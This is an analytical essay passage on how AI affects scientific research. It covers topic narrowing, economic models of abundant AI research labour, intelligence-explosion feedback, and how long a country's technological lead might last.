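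Even in mathematics, a proof isn't much use until somebody understands it. Tao writes that the field is moving from a scarcity of proofs to an abundance, and that AI produces them faster than people can check and understand them. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, although he expects some once mathematicians have absorbed the ideas. One of the results speeds up multiplication of very large numbers, but by so little that nobody is likely to use it.

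The number of people available to do this work may shrink. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, nearly all before the October release. About 70% said that over the previous few months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

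## Do AI tools spread researchers' attention or narrow it?

When companies set AI to work on lists of mathematical problems, people had already chosen the problems, many of which were obscure. Most scientists who use AI choose their own topics and have their careers to consider. If researchers miss easy discoveries because they work on the same topics, AI will help much more when it is used on other topics.

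### More papers, closer together

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared natural scientists who use AI with those who don't, using data on 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. But the AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics, and the papers that cited them engaged with one another 22% less.

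Hao and colleagues trained a language model to find AI papers by recognising AI methods in titles and abstracts. Its classifications agreed well with those of human experts, and it identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. Most of them used older kinds of machine learning, and the method misses uses that titles and abstracts don't mention, such as asking a chatbot for ideas.

They measured the range of topics with a second model, which turns each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random, found their average position and measured the distance from it to the farthest paper. They did the same for 1,000 non-AI papers and repeated the process 1,000 times. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for the AI papers.

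Engagement is how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite one another, and it is lower when the earlier work used AI. Ten such papers form 45 pairs. If citations linked nine of those pairs when the earlier work didn't use AI, they would link about seven when it did.

The 4.63% is therefore a difference between two groups of papers, one of them tiny, and doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that amount. Papers that share any method may look alike because they share vocabulary and because the method suits only some questions. A thousand papers that all used electron microscopes would probably also cover a narrower range of topics than a thousand chosen at random.

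It is also unclear whether AI led scientists to change topics. Hao and colleagues found that AI use had almost no relation to a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding, but was much more common where data were plentiful. AI may have drawn scientists to those topics, and the career rewards do give them a reason to move, but it may instead have been most useful to the scientists already there. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation.

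*When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports a similar concentration, with the five most popular topics in most fields accounting for a larger share of AI papers than of other papers. However, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) found that individual AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, a measure that combines novelty with citations. Papers that applied existing AI tools mostly combined old ideas in new ways and less often introduced new concepts. These findings are compatible with concentration, because papers can each be unusual for their field and still resemble one another.

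### Little sign of narrowing since ChatGPT

If chatbots were narrowing science, papers should have become more alike after 2022. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* by measuring how much wording randomly chosen pairs of papers shared, using the full text of 2.5 million papers. Physics and mathematics papers stayed as varied as before. Computer science papers had been growing more alike since at least 2015, so that trend began before 2022.

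The text of biomedical papers became much more similar after 2022, mainly because journals had standardised their passages on matters such as licensing and authors' contributions. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases, most of the change disappeared. Any study that infers topics from text could mistake this kind of standardisation for a narrowing of research.

*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found signs that researchers' attention has broadened. The study followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5% published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022, and papers in the major fields spread more evenly across topics. Scientists whose writing showed more signs of AI explored more widely, but they had already done so before 2022. The gap has grown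 since, but that alone doesn't show that AI caused the increase.

### How a breakthrough attracts a crowd

AI has clearly narrowed researchers' attention in one field, computer science, where it is a subject of research as well as a tool. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They measured the concentration of keywords with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every keyword is equally common and close to 1 when a few dominate. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and rose to 0.33 by 2025.

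AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% to more than 55% over the same period. In the full data, researchers switched between AI, systems and theory 918,862 times, and 53.8% of those switches were into AI. That share could be as high as 50% even if equal numbers entered and left AI, so the imbalance is smaller than it may seem. More researchers entered AI than left it every year, however.

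Lu and colleagues also tracked when ideas came into use and fell out of it. They counted a noun as a new idea once it had appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as abandoned after three years below that level. The number of new ideas surged after AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, and after the Transformer, then declined. The total number of ideas in use eventually fell too, modestly after AlexNet and steeply after the Transformer. It may be starting to fall again in the era of large language models, but Lu and colleagues say there are too few years of data for a firm claim.

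One argument is that each breakthrough attracts so many researchers that it uses up the variety needed for the next one. The crowding is well documented, but whether it does harm is less certain. A breakthrough can open up a batch of easy discoveries, as BERT did in language processing, and researchers may be right to pursue them quickly until they run out, which would produce the same rise and fall. Nouns are also a very rough measure of ideas.

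### Spreading attention by supplying data

AlphaFold2's protein predictions allow a better test of cause and effect because hundreds of thousands of them became available almost at once in July 2021. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied a catalogue of about 570,000 proteins, only 8% of which had a structure from experiments. The predictions added little information about those proteins but a great deal about the rest. As mentioned earlier, basic research on the rest increased by 15% to 40% relative to research on the 8%.

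Here AI spread attention, probably because it supplied data where there had been none. The tools that Hao and colleagues studied mostly needed existing data, which favours topics that are already heavily studied. But Hill and Stein found no matching rise in early drug research on the newly predicted proteins, although those results are noisy.

For experiments, however, Mohnen and Gans (2026) estimate in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* that when AlphaFold2 could predict a whole protein confidently, laboratories deposited 64% more follow-up structures for proteins they had already studied. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and structures with novel folds became less common. Laboratories have little reason to spend $100,000 determining a structure when a confident prediction is free. But later AI systems will learn from the results of these experiments, so they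 may have less data on unexplored areas.

*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* draws a more optimistic conclusion about the same experiments. It reports that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2, especially for proteins with confident predictions. The two results may be compatible, because a decline can stop without first structures becoming more common, but they give different impressions of the direction of laboratory research.

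### What AI suggests when nobody steers it

AI can also propose research. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models the background and central puzzle of recent papers, withheld the papers' hypotheses, and asked the models to propose their own. The 6,749 scientists who had written the papers then provided 25,139 sets of ratings, scoring the models' hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, likelihood of being true and their own willingness to adopt the idea.

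Models that answer immediately tended to produce similar ideas to one another. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps first, produced a wider range, but Bao and colleagues could not establish whether it was wider or narrower than the human range. The improvement is encouraging because most newer systems are reasoning models. However, a wide range of ideas may not include good ones, and the study did not test any of the ideas.

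Every model was less likely than the human authors to suggest that something has no effect. Bao and colleagues suspect this is because journals publish few negative results for models to learn from. The tendency may also depend on the request, since OpenAI's model produced plenty of counterexamples when it worked on mathematical conjectures.

The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, and their willingness to adopt an idea depended more on how likely it was to be true than on how novel it was. Scientists might therefore be reluctant to adopt neglected ideas that an AI proposed, much as grant reviewers are reluctant to support unusual proposals. Ding and colleagues also cite evidence that the AI-assisted proposals that did better at the NIH tended to be less distinctive.

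Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested AI systems meant to do research on their own. Each started from five related papers and was told to propose something novel. The systems' 219,655 ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers from the same areas, with mathematics the only exception among 12 fields. About 90% of the ideas introduced a method absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% introduced a new research question.

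Better instructions and literature searches moved AI-generated ideas farther from the papers they started from. On Tang and Yang's scale, ideas from a single prompt without a search were 0.265 from the starting papers, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited those papers. The system told to produce ideas "unlike anything seen before" reached 0.382, but its ideas were also more similar to one another than any other system's, so they had mostly moved in the same direction.

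The distance comparison may unfairly favour human papers, because a paper can cite another for a minor point and be about something else. Tang and Yang also found that AI ideas covered fewer of the following year's most common keywords, 28.5% against 36.5%. Lower coverage is a drawback for predicting popular topics, but not for finding neglected ones. Four of the five models were small, and the fifth, GPT-5.4, is no longer among the strongest. But GPT-5.4 produced the narrowest range of ideas of the five, so a more capable model does not necessarily explore more widely.

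### Sending AI where people don't go

Scientists today apply AI to topics that will advance their careers. An autonomous system has no career, so people can assign it to work for a month on an unfashionable question, even if the results may not be publishable. It can also read obscure papers in every language it can process. The studies of published papers are weak evidence about what would happen if people used AI in this way on a large scale.

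How researchers direct their attention could matter more than how much of it they have. The earlier example of uneven attention had 100 fashionable discoveries and 900 unfashionable ones, all equally easy. Suppose AI multiplies the research effort by ten.

| Where the effort goes | Discoveries made, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Original effort | 130 |
| Ten times the effort, with all the extra on fashionable topics | 144 |
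| Ten times the effort, in the original proportions | 454 |
| Ten times the effort, spread evenly | 914 |

These figures assume that attempts are independent, but attempts by copies of similar AI systems are not. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found correlations above 0.8 between the errors that leading models from four companies made in chemistry and physics. If two models each fail half of a set of questions and their failures have a correlation of 0.8, the second will solve 10% of the questions the first fails, compared with 50% if their failures were independent. Spreading AI across more topics doesn't help find discoveries that all the models overlook.

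Researchers can direct AI towards unfamiliar ideas, as three recent systems show. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a system for finding coherent research directions that existing groups of authors are poorly placed to think of. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) presents one that encourages proposals that depart from existing work but remain feasible. *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025) lets networks of AI agents explore large datasets without a set question. The ideas may still be poor, and experts must check the Night Science system's proposals, according to the paper.

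Two teams of AI agents, Google's Co-Scientist and a system called Robin, searched the literature and suggested new uses for existing drugs, according to Clinical Laboratory International (2026). Some of the drugs worked in cell tests for leukaemia and eye disease. Tang and Yang tested a version of Co-Scientist, among other systems, so a system can find promising candidates even if its ideas cover a fairly narrow range. But cell tests are weak evidence that a drug will help patients, and someone would still have to pay for the trials.

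An AI's capability may matter as well as its instructions. Bazzichi and colleagues describe theoretical models by Joshua Gans in which moderately good AI makes familiar areas easier to work in, so scientists stay in them, while AI above a certain level of ability leads scientists to attempt more novel research. Nobody knows whether current systems have reached that level outside mathematics.

Somebody must still choose the questions, and the company that pays for the computing may prefer a famous problem or a profitable drug. Falling costs should reduce the company's influence, because people with no stake in which topics are fashionable will be able to afford to try neglected ones. Hobbyists have already used AI tools to work on Erdős's forgotten questions and old ciphers.

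## How much would abundant AI research labour speed invention?

Today's AI tools mostly help scientists with work they were already doing. The change would be much larger if AI systems could do the researchers' jobs themselves, increasing a field's research labour 100-fold within a few years. The idea production function gives a first estimate of how much faster that field would advance.

### From more labour to years of progress

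"One year of ordinary progress" is the advance a field now makes in a year. Let m be the amount of effective research, meaning useful research excluding duplication, as a multiple of today's amount. Let p be the fall in research productivity with each year of ordinary progress, which equals β times the ordinary growth rate. For the American economy, p is about 5%, based on estimates by Bloom and colleagues.

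At first the field advances m times as fast as usual. By the time it has gained x years of ordinary progress, research productivity has shrunk by a factor of e^(−px), so the pace is:

m × e^(−px)

Adding up this shrinking pace over T calendar years gives the total:

years of ordinary progress = ln(1 + p × m × T) ÷ p

With 100 times the labour, no duplication and p at 5%, ten years would bring ln(51) ÷ 0.05, or about 79 years of ordinary progress. If research productivity did not fall at all, they would bring 1,000 years. Depletion therefore removes more than nine tenths of the gain, but progress still averages about eight times the normal pace.

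Nearly half of the 79 years of progress would come in the first year. By the end of the decade, the workforce would be advancing only about twice as fast as researchers do today. Having 200 times the labour instead of 100 would add only 14 years to the total.

Duplication reduces the jump in effective research. If λ is 0.5, 100 times the labour does only ten times as much useful research. But p also has to be lower, because past growth in research effort would have counted for half as much, so a smaller fall in productivity is enough to explain why progress didn't speed up. With m at 10 and p at 2.5%, the decade brings about 50 years of progress.

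Even this may overstate the speedup. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects that in standard growth models, every doubling of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into separate useful tasks and combine the results, and at some point those tasks run out. The article still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, but later.

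### When the equipment stays the same

The calculation so far assumes that extra researchers need no equipment or other capital. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated how easily labour and capital can replace each other in American research, measuring output by patent applications from 1968 to 2019. They found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8. When this elasticity is below 1, adding more of one input while the other stays fixed can raise output only up to a limit.

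At an elasticity of 0.75, and with equal weight on the two inputs (an assumption made here for simplicity), multiplying labour by L and capital by K gives:

m = (½ × L^(−1/3) + ½ × K^(−1/3))^(−3)

If L is 100 and K stays at 1, m is only about 4.5, and ten years of research yield about 23 years of progress. Unlimited labour would raise m to 8, and the same ten years would yield 32 years of progress.

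| 100 times the research labour | m | p | Progress in first year | Progress in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fall in productivity | 100 | 0 | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| Falling productivity | 100 | 5% | 36 years | 79 years |
| Falling productivity, λ = 0.5 | 10 | 2.5% | 9 years | 50 years |
| Falling productivity, same equipment | 4.5 | 5% | 4 years | 23 years |
| Falling productivity, ten times the equipment | 25 | 5% | 16 years | 52 years |
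| No fall in productivity, same equipment | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 years | 45 years |

In this example, the shortage of equipment is a tighter limit than depletion. Ending depletion would raise the total from 23 years to 45, while ending the equipment shortage would raise it to 79.

The estimate is a rough guide at best. It comes from a period in which research labour and capital each grew by a few percent a year, so applying it to a sudden 100-fold increase extrapolates a long way. Its measure of capital is accumulated R&D investment, which in the American national accounts includes researchers' salaries as well as laboratories and machines. If AI systems can design cheaper instruments or replace some experiments with simulations, labour will also substitute for equipment more easily than it used to.

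Growiec and colleagues also doubt that depletion is the problem. In their account, ideas are not getting harder to find, but researchers need ever better equipment to find them. However, they count new patents rather than measuring the percentage growth of the patent stock, which was 2.4% a year. With p at 2.4% instead of 5%, the decade would bring about 30 years of progress instead of 23, so the choice of measure changes the estimate by only about seven years.

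### Adding a backlog of neglected discoveries

The formula leaves out neglected discoveries. Suppose a field has neglected enough discoveries to equal five years of ordinary progress, and that making them would take a tenth of the usual work, or half a year of research at the field's present level of effort.

If the backlog needed only labour, the workforce with 4.5 times today's effective research would clear it in about six weeks. That would raise progress in the first year from 4 years' worth to almost 9. The gain over the decade would still be only about 5 years' worth, from 23 to 28, because the backlog can be used only once.

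A shortage of labour seems to have limited discovery in software security. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, mentions an OpenAI project in which AI found nearly a thousand weaknesses in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Each would let a user with limited access gain more control of a machine. The AI also checked the weaknesses and drafted repairs. The kernel's code is public, so anyone with enough skill and patience could have looked for them.

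If trials were missing, the burst would mostly fail to appear, and extra researchers would just make the queue of untested drugs longer.

Free labour would help somewhat if money was the obstacle. By the estimates given earlier, an AI doing all the monitoring and auditing for free would cut the cost of a typical trial from $41,000 per patient to between $25,000 and $31,000, still at least 50 times what the RECOVERY trial spent per patient. A company that could not profit from an old drug before would still be unable to profit at the lower cost. The missing uses of old drugs would also add only an estimated 3% to 12% to the value of their existing uses.

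### Seven hours a week

Scientists already report a queue of this kind. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. It also surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time back into research.

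For someone who works 45 hours a week, that means doing the same work in 38 hours, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking the AI's output.

About 44% of the scientists said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. We would expect these answers if labour had become more abundant but equipment had not. However, the respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted heavy AI users, and they estimated their own time savings.

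A growing backlog is also less encouraging if its ideas are poor. Codreanu told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that the study did not examine their quality, though he suspects many are worth testing. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so much of the backlog may be obvious next steps, with few neglected discoveries.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which covers 2025, reports that few AI discoveries have been confirmed by experiment. Automated laboratories could shorten the wait for experimental tests, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built automated research systems, told Hall that they can mostly handle only some chemistry experiments. Work with animals is much harder to automate.

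### Weak links

Charles Jones sees weak links of this kind throughout the economy. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a formula. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output rises by a factor of:

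(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which automating all cognitive work, a third of the economy, would raise output by about 19%.

The ceiling of 8 for unlimited research labour comes from the same formula, with s at one half and σ at 0.75. With σ at 0.3, the ceiling would fall to 1.35, and ten years of unlimited research labour would produce about 10 years of ordinary progress, compared with 8 years from today's research effort held constant. So the forecast ranges from almost no effect to a tripling of the pace depending on σ, which nobody has measured for AI researchers.

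These calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which ideas and automation increase each other, using the β of 3 from Bloom and colleagues. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and incomes become infinite around 2060, unless some tasks always need people.

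Both paths depend on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti call the paper preliminary, and they used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks had been automated in the past, a step they describe as "heroic". The faster path also starts at 4.2% growth, about twice the actual rate.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even the fastest scenario, which it puts at 13% growth by 2040, underestimates how fast automation will happen. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%. That is one person's forecast, but much of the disagreement between the two sides is about the speed of automation.

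National income is also an imperfect guide to invention. A country could develop a new weapon, or a cure for a rare disease, without any visible effect on economic growth. Weak links in car repair and child care hold back GDP without slowing physics research.

### When AI researchers improve AI

The strongest case for a large acceleration concerns AI research itself. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published several models of this acceleration. Its researcher Tom Davidson also co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with a group that includes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

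In the earlier formula the workforce jumps once and then stays the same size. AI researchers who improve AI software also enlarge their own workforce, because better software lets the same computers run more or abler researchers. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) points out that the underlying equation is the familiar idea production function. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, the number of effective researchers grows in proportion to the quality of the software, A, and the equation becomes:

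growth rate of A = α × A^(λ − β)

Growth now accelerates if λ is larger than β, and fades if it is smaller. Chan and colleagues call the ratio λ ÷ β the returns to research effort, r, and cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. With λ at 1, these estimates correspond to a β of roughly 0.5 to 0.8, much lower than the 3 for the whole economy. On this evidence, depletion does slow AI research, but not enough to stop the feedback loop.

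Computing power and training time may well limit the loop too. Chan and colleagues report that the loop would probably not take off if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the size of the largest models. The evidence on whether this happens is mixed. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If each advance required training a new model from scratch, there could be only about four generations a year, however many researchers there were. But developers can also improve an existing model without starting again.

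Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the loop to other industries. In their simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation advances fast enough. In Jones and Tonetti's model, infinite growth takes decades to arrive because machines take over the last tasks much more slowly.

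*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) tries to derive the conditions for an explosion from how fast automation is happening. It notes that earlier models, including Forethought's, start with AI research fully automated. Modelling the pace of automation is more useful, because the last few tasks could take longer to automate than all the others. By Anthropic's figures, the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. That is very fast, but the remaining 74% may contain the hardest parts.

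Forecasts of infinite growth have a poor record. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population data and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to turn any such curve into an S-shape, though they say nobody knows at what point growth would start to slow in AI research.

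They are more confident that the kind of work today's AI can do will become cheap. Better chips, more spending and more efficient software together increase the effective supply of computing about tenfold every year. At that rate, the supply of AI labour would grow 100-fold in two years and 10-billion-fold in ten. Even if spending on computers stopped growing, a task that costs $1 billion to run today would cost just under $1,000 in a decade.

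In the formula without equipment, 10 billion times the labour for ten years yields about 450 years of progress. If equipment stays at today's level and the elasticity is 0.75, the same labour yields 32 years. Once labour is this plentiful, progress depends almost entirely on how soon researchers can get more laboratories, test sites and factories, or learn to do without them.

### Proofs, chips, drugs and weapons

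The speed-up will therefore differ between fields. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that it depends on the share of a field's research tasks that AI performs, how productive AI is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

Mathematics and ordinary software come closest to having no equipment limit, since a computer can do the work and check much of it. The AI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem needed only computing power. Genewein and colleagues also mention a 500,000-line program that AI translated into another programming language in less than two weeks. In these fields, several decades' progress in a year or two is plausible, and such a burst may have begun in parts of mathematics.

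AI can speed up chip design, but factories and their machines take years to build. Productivity in chip research falls by about 7% for each year of ordinary progress. With 4.5 times today's effective research, ten years would yield roughly 20 years of ordinary progress, or ten doublings of transistor density instead of five, if that is physically possible.

Trials cause the same problem in drug research, and they also add a delay that the formula leaves out. If a drug takes three years in the laboratory and seven in trials, doing the laboratory work instantly would cut the total from ten years to seven, and patients would see no benefit for the first seven years. As with old drugs, choosing better candidates would help more. If AI tripled the share of trials that succeed, and research productivity for new drugs kept falling at the 3.5% a year that Bloom and colleagues found, a decade would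 produce about 20 years of ordinary progress once the first results arrived.

Nobody has estimated p for weapons or heavy industry, but the main steps there are physical. If a missile takes two years to design, four to build and test and another four to produce in quantity, instant design would shorten the total from ten years to eight. Chan and colleagues concede that even AI systems far more capable than people might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. A government in a hurry could drop some of the regulation and pay for parallel tests, as governments did in the Second World War, but it would still have to build the factories.

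### How long would a lead last?

To gain a decisive advantage, a country or company has to get far ahead of its rivals and stay ahead long enough to use the lead. Suppose a leader has 100 times today's research labour, a rival has ten times, and both start on the same day.

| | Lead after one year | Lead after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No equipment limit | 28 years of progress | 43 years of progress |
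| Same equipment, elasticity 0.75 | 1.6 years | 7 years |

The leader's technology would be a generation ahead within months if equipment were not a limit. When equipment is limited, a tenfold advantage in AI labour produces an initial lead of a year or two, which the rival could reduce by copying. Leads of that size are not always decisive. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union and did not use that time to stop the Soviets from building one.

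A backlog of neglected discoveries changes the timing of the lead more than its size. With today's equipment, the leader clears the five-year backlog from the earlier example in six weeks and the rival in ten, so for about a month the leader has discoveries that the rival lacks. If the rival gets comparable AI a year later, the gap lasts about a year. Who can start looking first, and whether they can use the discoveries before anyone else finds them, therefore matter more than how easy the discoveries are to make.

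Cyberweapons fit that description much better than missiles. An attacker can use a thousand unknown weaknesses in an operating system the day they are found, because nothing has to be manufactured. Charles Jones adds that weak links, which slow the benefits of AI, may speed up the harm, because an attacker needs to break only one to bring down something like the financial system. Chan and colleagues also use cyberspace as their example of where a modest military lead might become decisive. Defenders can use the same AI to find and repair the weaknesses, as the Linux project did, so even in cyberspace the lead depends on how fast everyone else installs the repairs.
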